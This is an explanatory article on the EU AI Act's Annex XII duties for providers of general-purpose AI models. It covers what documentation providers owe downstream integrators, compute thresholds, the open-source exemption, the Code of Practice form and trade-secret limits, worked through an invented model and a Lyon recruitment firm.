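# Annex XII of the EU AI Act: what providers of general-purpose AI models must tell those who build on them

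## Who owes the information, to whom and since when

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products and services such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a component in many systems. Annex XII lists the minimum information that the provider of such a model must give the companies that build on it.

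The original design of the AI Act made the provider of the AI system the main party responsible under the law, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation. Lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for models after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared during the negotiations.

The two sets of rules meet when one company builds a system on another company's model. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells recruitment software built on a language model that it reaches through another company's programming interface (API). The firm answers for the software, but it did not make the model. Its own tests can show how the model behaves, but not what data went into it. According to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 101*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the duty exists because downstream providers, the companies that integrate a model into their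 own systems, need a good understanding of it, both to build the product and to meet their legal obligations.

### What the duty consists of

The duty itself stands in Article 53(1)(b). Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, a model provider must draw up information and documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model. The documentation has to satisfy two requirements:

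- (i) It must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act.
- (ii) It must contain, at a minimum, the items in Annex XII.

A provider must meet both requirements, so one that fills in every line of the list has met (ii) but may still fall short of (i). This is a practical risk because the European Commission's online text of *Annex XII* has no line for known weaknesses or test results. A provider that stops at the list could tell the Lyon firm the model's maximum input length but nothing about how well it handles French CVs. A proviso protecting trade secrets applies to both requirements.

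Recital 101, which gives the article's rationale, mentions obligations "under this or other regulations", but requirement (i) of the article covers only obligations under the AI Act. If a maker of medical software needs facts about the model to comply with medical-device law, the recital supports its request, but the article gives it no clear right to them, and a recital creates no duty of its own.

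Article 53 also requires two other documents, and all three deal with training data, which makes them easy to confuse.

| | File for the authorities | Documentation for downstream providers | Public training summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII | Article 53(1)(d) |
| Reader | AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build, or plan to build, on the model | Everyone |
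| Delivery | On request | Without waiting for a request | Publication |
| Main subject | Training and testing, evaluation results, computing resources, energy use | Capabilities and limits, technical integration, training data | Content used for training |
| Open-source exemption available | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. The row on delivery follows the Commission's FAQ, which states that providers must offer the downstream documentation proactively. The article's wording, "make available", could also mean a more passive duty.

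### Whether the model is general-purpose

The first question for a company is whether its model counts as general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but does not quantify it. As a rough guide, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough under Recital 98. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and if it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. The eight models it examined took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

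The compute threshold is only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold falls within it. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

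Take an invented language model with 73 billion parameters (7.3 × 10¹⁰), the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), the word fragments in which such models process text. For large language models of the common "dense transformer" design, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six consists of roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to correct the model during training. For this model, the product is 6 × 7.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 66 times the indicator, so the model is almost certainly general-purpose.

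It is also below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes further duties on its provider. The margin is smaller than it looks, because for this comparison the developer must also count the computing it spends on later fine-tuning and on generating any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible.

### Who its provider is

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. This applies wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the Union must normally appoint a representative in the Union before placing its model on the market. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider.

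"Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply in the Union. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include offering a model through an API, as a download or in a chatbot on a website. It also includes purely internal use if the model is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that builds its own model into its own product has also placed the model on the market, and has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

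A developer may supply its model only outside the EU, to a customer that then sells a product containing it inside the EU. On the Commission's reading, the model reaches the EU market with the product, and the developer is the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's integration into systems meant for that market, the customer becomes the provider of the model.

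The Lyon firm would owe the authorities a technical file on a model it never trained. It could not use Article 53 to get the information from the developer, because the developer would no longer be a provider under the Act. Anyone who buys a model from outside the Union therefore has good reason to read the licence's territorial clause first.

### When open-source release removes the duty

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source providers from preparing both the documentation for authorities and the documentation for downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it.

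Many models whose weights anyone can download fail the first condition. The European Commission rules out licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate. Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model. The Commission counts indirect charges, such as letting academics use the model for free while businesses pay, or hosting it exclusively on a site that carries paid advertising. Providers can sell optional support without losing the exemption.

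The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk, so a provider can lose the exemption by training its model further. If the developer of the invented model released it under a qualifying licence and then used another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it, the total would pass 10²⁵. The model would then be presumed to have systemic risk, and the developer would have the full documentation duty, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was not among the most advanced.

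In the Commission's view, the public usage information for an exempt model must cover its capabilities, limitations and technical means of integration, so a company that builds on the model still gets a good part of what Article 53(1)(b) would have secured. For training data, the company has only the public summary, which exempt providers must still publish.

### Who is entitled to it

Model providers owe the information to companies that build AI systems. A company that only uses a finished system, which the Act calls a deployer, has no right to the information under Article 53(1)(b). In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market. That employer is not the model's provider and does not have to check the model's compliance.

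A company can be a downstream provider without selling software. Under Article 3, the provider of an AI system can be a company that puts it into service under its own name, and putting into service includes supply "for own use". So a bank that buys chat licences for its staff is a deployer, while a bank that connects the same model to its own files and runs the result as an in-house assistant is a downstream provider and can expect the documentation.

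The entitlement begins before a company integrates a model, because Article 53(1)(b) covers providers "who intend to integrate" one. It does not use the term "downstream provider", which Article 3(68) defines as a provider that "integrates" a model, with a reference to contractual relations where the model comes from another company. A company still choosing among three models therefore falls within Article 53(1)(b) for all three, even if it has signed no contract. The information is most useful at this stage, because a limitation discovered after the product is built is expensive to design around.

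The article does not specify how serious the intention must be or how a company is to show it. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a start-up working on its first product, which is not yet, strictly, a "provider" of any AI system because it has placed none on the market. Excluding such start-ups would defeat the purpose in Recital 101, so the better view is that the duty covers them too.

### When a customer becomes a provider

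Companies often fine-tune the models they build on by training them further on their own data. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is again computing power, namely whether the modification used more than a third of the amount used for the original training.

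For the invented model, the threshold is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, a modifier that retrains all the parameters would reach it after about 5 trillion tokens. If the Lyon firm tunes the model on 100 million tokens of old job applications, it uses about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking.

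The arithmetic requires the original figure, which a modifier may not have. Annex XII obliges the provider to disclose the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens or the total compute. For a modifier that cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds:

- a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the original model poses systemic risk;
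- a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, if it does not.

The invented model belongs in the second group, so a modifier who does not know its training compute crosses the threshold after about 76 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, or 66 times sooner. Anyone who plans heavy fine-tuning should therefore ask for the training compute, even though Annex XII does not list it.

When someone fine-tunes a model through an API, the original provider may itself count as the one making the change, because it keeps control of the parameters. The Commission decides this case by case.

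A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, mainly what it changed and what new data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model counts as posing it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

### The dates, and the amendments of 2026

Three dates govern the duty, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lay them out:

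- **2 August 2025:** the obligations began to apply to providers that place new models on the market.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained its powers of enforcement, including fines.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

In the year between the first two dates providers owed the information, but the Commission could not punish them for withholding it.

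The 2027 deadline may also cover some versions released after August 2025. The European Commission treats everything that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as a single model, whatever names the provider sells it under. A version released in autumn 2026 may therefore count as an old model if it descends from a run whose first product was on the EU market before August 2025. A customer can't tell from the release date which deadline applies and has to ask the provider, because the answer may depend on non-public details of the training.

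In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in many places and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change this duty. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and the Commission's online edition marks no change in Article 53 or Annex XII. The deadline for older models is still 2 August 2027, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. The Commission could still change the list without new legislation, because Article 53(6) empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act as the technology develops.

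## Preparing the documentation item by item

Annex XII has eleven items, and a provider could answer most of them in a single line. In the European Commission's version, the eight items under point 1 cover the model in general, and the three under point 2 cover its components and development. The list seldom specifies how detailed an answer must be, so how much a customer learns depends largely on how seriously the provider takes the separate requirement to give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

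### The eleven items

Item 1(a) covers the tasks the model is intended to perform and the type and nature of the AI systems that can incorporate it. An integrator needs this to check whether the provider had a product like its own in mind. An answer such as "a wide range of language tasks" is true of almost every language model, so it does not help the Lyon firm. A useful answer names the tasks and languages the provider trained and tested the model for, and states whether the provider considers it suitable for scoring people or only for drafting and summarising text.

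The acceptable use policy (1(b)) and the licence (1(h)) set legal limits on what customers may do with the model. The policy lists prohibited uses, and the licence determines whether customers may modify the model, redistribute it or sell products that contain it. If the policy forbids automated decisions about employment, the Lyon firm needs to know before it writes any code. The provider should supply the current text with its date and explain how it will announce changes, since a policy can change after the product is on sale.

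Item 1(c) covers the release date and the methods of distribution. The method of distribution determines who controls changes to the model. The provider can update a hosted model, and the customer's product may then behave differently overnight, whereas weights that a customer has downloaded stay the same. It helps to list every channel and state whether all of them offer the same version. Annex XII does not require the date on which data collection ended, so the release date gives only a rough idea of how recent the model's knowledge is.

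Engineers will turn first to the items on connecting the model to a product: how the model interacts with outside hardware and software (1(d)), the versions of relevant software (1(e)), and the technical means of integration, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools (2(a)). Version numbers matter because a model may fail to load under an older software library. If the model can search the web or query a database, the provider should explain how the model calls these tools and what format it expects the results in. The Lyon firm would need this information to connect the model to its applicant files.

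Item 1(f) covers the architecture and the number of parameters, which a customer that hosts the model itself can use to work out how much memory to buy. At two bytes per parameter, a common setting, the invented model's 73 billion parameters take up 146 gigabytes before it processes any text, so they do not fit on one 80-gigabyte processor. The architecture affects the running costs. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters work on each token, and a useful answer gives both that number and the total.

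Items 1(g) and 2(b) both cover the modality (text, images and so on) and format of the inputs and outputs, and 2(b) adds their maximum size. For a language model, this is mainly the context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If the invented model has a window of 128,000 tokens and each job application takes up 2,000, the Lyon firm can compare at most 64 applicants in one pass, and somewhat fewer in practice because the job description and the answer also take up space.

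Item 2(c) is the hardest to answer well. It covers the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, provenance and curation (how the developer cleaned and filtered it). A customer can measure a model's speed or error rate but cannot reconstruct the data. A useful answer for the Lyon firm would give the share of French text, the main sources, and what the filters removed. For instance, a filter that deletes pages with personal data may have removed most of the CVs.

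### How the form divides the information

Providers can use the Model Documentation Form in the Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice as a template. Independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

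Measure 1.1 of Oliver and Bommasani's Transparency Chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have at least the information listed in the form ready when they place a model on the market. They may use their own layout.

In the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, each piece of information has three boxes beside it, for the AI Office, the national authorities and downstream providers. A cross marks the intended recipients. The entries correspond to Annex XII as follows:

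| Annex XII item | Entry in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Intended uses; suitable types of system | Description | Description | Description |
| 1(b) | Acceptable use policy | Link or copy | Link or copy | Link or copy |
| 1(c) | Release dates, worldwide and in the EU | Dates | Dates | Dates |
| 1(c) | Distribution channels | Channels used in the EU, with links and level of access | Same as AI Office | Channels open to downstream providers |
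| 1(d), 1(e) | Required hardware; required software | Nothing | Nothing | Description |
| 1(f) | Architecture | Description | Description | Description |
| 1(f) | Total model size | Number of parameters | Range | Range |
| 1(g), 2(b) | Input and output modalities | Tick-boxes | Tick-boxes | Tick-boxes |
| 2(b) | Maximum input size | Figure | Nothing | Figure |
| 2(b) | Maximum output size | Nothing | Nothing | Figure |
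| 1(h) | Licence | Link to the licence | Link to the licence | Type of licence |
| 2(a) | Technical means of integration | Nothing | Nothing | Description |
| 2(c) | Data type and provenance | Tick-boxes | Tick-boxes | Tick-boxes |
| 2(c) | Data curation | General description | General description | General description |

In several places the form calls for less detail than the annex. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", but downstream providers get one of eight ranges. For provenance, the provider ticks up to six boxes: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, and data collected through other means. A provider that took one per cent of its data from users would tick the same box as one that took half. For curation, the recommended length is 300 words.

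The form also has no box for format, which the annex lists alongside modality and maximum size. It narrows the annex's item on how the model interacts with outside hardware and software to what the model requires. A provider that offers its model through an API can enter "N/A" for hardware, and also for software if customers need none in particular. Its customers may then not learn from the form that the model can operate other programs.

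A signatory that gives a range for the number of parameters can point to the Commission's endorsement of the Code. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because the Code states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that wants to be safe can give the exact number.

The authorities can also ask for much that downstream providers do not get: the design of the training process and the reasons for it, the number of data points, the languages and subject areas of the data, measures against bias, training time, compute and energy use. The recommended lengths add up to 1,120 words for the entries that go to downstream providers and 2,720 for those that go to the AI Office.

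The documentation form has no entry for evaluation results or known limitations, although *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) counts known limitations among the details that the form encourages providers to record. The closest entry is the one on suitable systems, where the provider may describe either the systems into which the model can be integrated or those into which it should not be. A provider can therefore list only the suitable systems and never mention a weakness. To meet requirement (i), the provider should attach at least a page on what the model does badly and how the provider tested this.

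### The form filled in for the invented model

The invented model below illustrates the differences. Its 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens are the form's example figures, and its other details are assumptions. The authorities see the information in their columns only if they ask for it.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Lyon firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50B–100B | 50B–100B |
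| Architecture | Dense transformer | Dense transformer | Dense transformer |
| Maximum text input | 128,000 tokens | No figure | 128,000 tokens |
| Data provenance | Web crawling, public datasets, synthetic data | Same | Same |
| Size of training data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | No figure |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | No figure |
| Measures against bias | Description | Description | Nothing |
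| Required hardware | Nothing | Nothing | N/A (API) |

From the public training summary, the Lyon firm can recover part of what is missing. The summary's template has size ranges for the data, and for this model the developer would tick "more than 10 trillion tokens". Together with the lower end of the parameter range, this gives a minimum for the training compute:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

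The true figure is about twice as high, but the minimum is still useful to a company that plans heavy fine-tuning. A third of it is 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30 times the fixed threshold that the Commission's guidelines set for modifiers who cannot estimate the original compute. The calculation works only for dense models. For a mixture of experts, using the total number of parameters overstates the compute, and the form has no entry for active parameters.

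### Whether Annex XII is a subset of Annex XI

A provider might hope to write one file for the authorities and delete rows from it to make the version for customers. Punzi and colleagues give this idea some support by describing Annex XII as a "strict subset" of Annex XI, which would mean that everything in Annex XII also appears in Annex XI.

A customer version made only by deleting parts of the Annex XI documentation would lack facts that engineers need on the first day. Eight of Annex XII's eleven items have a counterpart in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. However, Annex XI has no item on interaction with outside hardware and software or on software versions, and it lists the modality and format of inputs and outputs but not their maximum size. Its "infrastructure" and "tools" could be read to cover some of the hardware, but software versions and maximum size would still be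 missing.

The broader complaint of Punzi and colleagues is justified. Only Annex XI covers the design of the training process, the number of data points, bias detection, compute and energy, and it requires a "detailed description" where Annex XII requires only a description.

The form does not follow either list exactly. Both annexes include the technical means of integration, yet the form marks that entry for downstream providers only. The form also marks maximum input size for the AI Office, although Annex XI does not mention it.

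Article 53(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the authorities' file to include evaluation results for every model, but Annex XI lists them only in its second section, which covers models with systemic risk. The Code deals with that section in its Safety and Security Chapter. The developer of the invented model therefore has to record its evaluation results for the authorities, but the form has no place for them.

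### Updates and old versions

Article 53 requires providers to keep the documentation up to date but sets no period for keeping old versions. Signatories of the Code commit under Measure 1.1 to update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release a new version of the same model, and to keep each earlier version until ten years after the model came onto the market. If the invented model reached the market on 1 October 2026, its developer would keep all superseded versions until 1 October 2036, so it could discard a version from 2035 after about a year. The Code does not define a "relevant" change, but a larger context window or a new source of training data would surely count, since both alter an answer in the form.

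Under Measure 1.3, signatories also check the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended alteration. To do this, they can follow *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for AI systems, models and datasets. It recommends treating each version as a fixed record of one moment, so that a team can later reconstruct why a system behaved as it did. The form's fields for a version number and the date of the last update make this easy.

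Signatories promise customers only the most recent documentation, although they keep the old versions. The Lyon firm should therefore save a dated copy of what it received and note which version of the model it tested.

### What providers have published

Providers do not have to publish their documentation, and some give it out case by case. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page directs customers to a contact form for requesting model documentation. Anyone can, however, read the public training summary.

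OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts the training data at more than 10 trillion text tokens, a billion images and a million hours each of audio and video. It gives no parameter count. According to the summary, OpenAI collected some of the data as late as February 2026, and the text is strongest in English, with substantial amounts in the EU's official languages. A downstream provider would not learn the collection date or the language mix from the form.

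The summary also shows how little the provenance boxes can convey. OpenAI reports using public datasets, private data from third parties, data from its own web crawling, user data from products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data, and material that it and its contractors created, so it would presumably tick all six boxes on the form.

Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities, is at the other extreme and is close to the invented model in size. Swiss AI's model card lists versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, with a context window of 65,536 tokens. It also gives the earliest version of the software library that can load the model, which is the kind of answer item 1(e) calls for. The project's paper, *Apertus*, reports that the developers curated the data by removing toxic and personal content and retroactively respecting website owners' objections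 to crawling.

The limitations section of Swiss AI's card warns that the output may be inaccurate, inconsistent or biased. That is true of every language model, so a customer with a specific product in mind would have to use the test results instead.

Apertus probably qualifies for the open-source exemption, in which case its developers disclose more than the Act requires. Swisscom (2025) announced that the project had released the weights, the training code and documentation of the data under a permissive licence, and had taken the Act's transparency obligations into account. Even so, AIAL's outside assessment, *Apertus v1.5*, gave the training summary of the newer Apertus 1.5 only a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The developers had declared that they used crawlers but gave no details.

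These two cases are too small a sample to represent the whole market. In *MÖVE*, a study for Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored the public documentation of 39 models from 13 providers. They used 21 questions, 20 of them derived from the form, and gave each answer zero, one or two points. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, and Apertus 70B scored highest with 38.

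Providers did worst on the half of item 1(a) that covers the types of AI system a model suits, failing to describe them for 38 of the 39 models. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that providers prefer to market their models as suitable for everything. Only seven models came with full documentation of data curation. Documentation of architecture and size earned 97% of the possible points, so the form's parameter ranges matter mainly for the few closed models whose size is secret.

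Models from signatories of the Code scored barely higher overall than the rest (27.6 against 26.3), and lower on training data. Many of the non-signatories' models have open weights, and developers of such models tend to publish more about how they made them. The study measured only public information, so a provider with a low score may still give its customers complete documentation. The sample also includes older models such as GPT-4o, to which the duty does not apply until August 2027. The scoring involved judgement, and a companion paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), reports that one researcher did most of it and a second checked a subset.

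A much larger study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), searched for mentions of the Act on Hugging Face, the biggest platform for sharing models. It covered all available public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to impose fines. The search looked for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA" in 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or demo), about a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages. Two people independently labelled each of the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96% of them. The abbreviation caused most of the false matches, partly because it is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

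After exclusions, including texts not in English, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits left. That is about one card in 3,000. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others passed the responsibility to whoever used it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that such statements focus on who is responsible rather than on how to comply. One owner claimed exemption because the model's training had used less than 10²³ FLOP, mistaking the indicator in the Commission's guidelines for a limit in the Act.

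The low count does not prove that documentation is missing. Most repositories do not contain a general-purpose model, many of those that do may fall under the open-source exemption, and the search would have missed a card that covered all eleven items without naming the Act.

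## What may be withheld, and what to do about a refusal

Article 53(1)(b) does not require a model provider to tell its customers everything about a model. In the European Commission's text, the duty applies "without prejudice to" the need to protect intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets under EU and national law. A provider that declines to answer a question will most likely rely on this clause. Whether the clause justifies the refusal depends on what counts as a trade secret, and on whether secrecy can excuse a provider from supplying the information listed in Annex XII at all.

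### The three-part test

Directive (EU) 2016/943, the EU's law on trade secrets, sets three conditions:

1. The information is secret: people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The company in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Information must meet all three, so a provider cannot create a trade secret just by marking a document confidential.

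An acceptable use policy fails the test immediately. Providers give it to every customer, and it works only if people read it.

Whether the number of parameters is a trade secret depends on the model. If anyone can download the model's weights, anyone can count its parameters, so the number is not secret. The exact size of a closed model may be a trade secret if the company has restricted who knows it, because competitors could use it to estimate what the model costs to run. The company can still publish a range without revealing the exact figure.

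The provider has a stronger case for keeping the data mixture secret, meaning the proportions in which it combined web pages, books, code and other material. Under the directive, information can be secret in "the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a mixture can qualify even if every component is public. The case is much weaker for the broad categories of data, because the provider has to disclose those in its public training summary.

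The Lyon firm can also find some things out by testing the model. The directive allows a company to learn a secret by testing a product that is available to the public, unless a valid obligation, such as a contract term, restricts it. If the firm's tests show that the model misreads French diplomas, the provider can hardly treat that weakness as a secret.

The proviso also mentions "confidential business information", which the directive does not define. A provider may try to use this wider term to withhold material that fails the three-part test. It would then need to point to another rule that protects the material, since the proviso refers to protection "in accordance with Union and national law".

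### Whether secrecy can limit the eleven items

On one reading, the provider must supply all eleven items in Annex XII, and secrecy limits only what a customer can demand beyond them under requirement (i), a good understanding of the model. The main support for this reading is the phrase "at a minimum" in requirement (ii), which would mean little if a provider could plead secrecy and supply less. Article 53(7) also mentions trade secrets among the information "obtained pursuant to this Article", which implies that some secrets will be disclosed, but these could be only the secrets in the authorities' file.

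On the other reading, secrecy can also limit what providers must disclose about the listed items. The proviso opens the sentence containing both requirements, and the grammar does not confine it to the first. Article 53(1)(a), which covers the file for the authorities, has no such proviso, although the two annexes overlap heavily. The legislators therefore seem to have accepted that customers might learn less than the authorities.

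The trade secrets directive treats a disclosure as lawful where EU law requires it, so it gives a provider no independent right to refuse. It does not settle the matter, because the two readings disagree about whether the AI Act requires the disclosure.

The parameter ranges in the Model Documentation Form fit the second reading better, since the annex lists the number of parameters and customers get only a range. But this is limited evidence, because national authorities get the same range even though providers have no secrecy proviso to invoke against them. The drafters may have considered a range precise enough for both groups.

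Even the second reading does not justify leaving an item blank when a less precise answer would protect the secret. To be safe under either reading, a provider can answer every item, give exact figures under a confidentiality agreement, and state where it has left out detail so that the customer knows what to ask about.

### A comparison with credit scoring

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar conflict under data protection law in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, argued that because of a trade secret it did not have to explain more than it already had. The information it had given her indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted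 the assessment.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. If the company believed that the explanation contained trade secrets, it had to give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much she could see. An Austrian rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case assessment. The Court also repeated that companies should, where possible, communicate in a way that does not infringe the rights of others.

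By this reasoning, a claim of secrecy would not by itself settle whether a provider may withhold information listed in Annex XII. If the developer of the invented model refused to tell the Lyon firm how much of its training text was French, a neutral body would examine the figure and might order partial disclosure, such as a range. The AI Office could do this, because it can request information that customers never see.

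The analogy has clear limits. The judgment interprets Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives individuals a right to information about the use of their data. That right protects a fundamental right, whereas a downstream provider is a business that wants information about a supplier's product. The duty to hand disputed material to an authority also comes from the GDPR, and Article 53 of the AI Act has no equivalent procedure for disputes between companies.

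*Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) nevertheless argues for bringing the judgment's logic into the AI Act. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, proposes that companies should have to show specific and proportionate harm from disclosure, and should have 30 days to substantiate a confidentiality claim. These proposed reforms concern what regulators can see rather than what customers can. Gauci also reads the judgment as creating a presumption in favour of transparency, which goes further than the balancing the Court required.

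### How the Act protects a secret after disclosure

A provider will be more willing to disclose a secret if the recipient has to keep it. Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to all information obtained under Article 53, but it is uncertain whether those rules bind a private company such as the Lyon firm.

The confidentiality rules in *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bind the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the organisations that assess certain high-risk products) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". A downstream provider that uses the documentation to comply with the Act arguably fits that description. In the introduction to the Code's Transparency Chapter, Oliver and Bommasani write that recipients of any of the information in the form must respect its confidentiality, which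 supports this reading.

Other parts of the texts suggest that Article 78 is aimed at public bodies. It protects information that people obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", and its remaining paragraphs deal almost entirely with authorities. Recital 167 describes the purpose as trustful cooperation between authorities, although it too refers to "all parties involved". The form mentions Article 78 only for information shared with the AI Office and national authorities.

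Articles 53(7) and 78 together probably bind downstream providers to confidentiality, since Article 53(7) makes no exception for them. But relying on that alone would be risky, because Article 78 does not specify how a recipient may use the information internally or what it is liable for if the information leaks. A confidentiality agreement can settle both points. It also helps preserve trade-secret protection, because a company that sends sensitive figures to thousands of customers without restriction will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to protect them.

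Article 53 neither provides for confidentiality agreements nor forbids them. A provider can probably ask for one before it releases sensitive details, including from a company that is still comparing models. It has no good reason to ask for one before it sends its acceptable use policy. The Lyon firm should not sign an agreement that prevents it from using the information in its own compliance documents or showing it to authorities, notified bodies and its lawyers. Such a restriction would defeat requirement (i), that the documentation enable customers to meet their own obligations.

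### Requesting more than the form contains

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a signatory that places a model on the market publishes contact details on its website, or by other suitable means if it has no website. Downstream providers can use these details to request the relevant parts of the documentation "or other necessary information".

The form and the measure differ slightly on who has to act first. The form states that providers should proactively make the information for downstream providers available, while the measure provides for a contact point where access can be requested. The two are compatible if signatories offer the standard documentation to known customers without waiting for a request and use the contact point for everyone else. A provider can't identify a company that is only considering its model, so that company has to ask. An existing customer that has received nothing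 should ask too, if only to have a dated record of the request.

A customer can request information that the form doesn't cover. Oliver and Bommasani's text commits signatories to provide additional information if it is necessary for the two purposes in requirement (i), understanding the model and complying with the Act. The first purpose covers only the capabilities and limitations that matter for integrating the model into the customer's system. The measure joins the two purposes with "and", which leaves open whether a piece of information must serve both. A careful request therefore explains how the information serves each. The commitment is also subject to trade secret protection, in much the same words as the Act.

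The Code does not give examples of necessary information. The following table shows how the test might apply to questions from the Lyon firm.

| Question | Is the answer necessary? | Can the provider plead secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model misread French CVs? | Yes, if the provider has tested this | Hardly, because customers can measure it |
| What share of the training text was French? | Probably, because it helps the firm to anticipate weaknesses | Perhaps for the exact share, but a range would help |
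| How much computing power did training take? | Only if the firm plans heavy fine-tuning and may become a model provider | Perhaps for the exact figure, but an approximate one would help |
| What was the exact data mixture? | Probably not | Yes, if the provider has kept it secret |

The measure refers to necessary information and does not clearly oblige a provider to run new tests. If nobody has tested the model on French CVs, it is useful for the provider to say so, because the firm then knows it must do the testing itself.

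Signatories must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after they receive the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". If the provider receives the Lyon firm's questions on 1 December 2026, it must answer by 15 December. The Code does not define exceptional circumstances. A serious security incident might qualify, but a routine backlog of requests should not, or the limit would have little effect. The limit may not cover the standard documentation, because the sentence that sets it comes right after the one on additional information.

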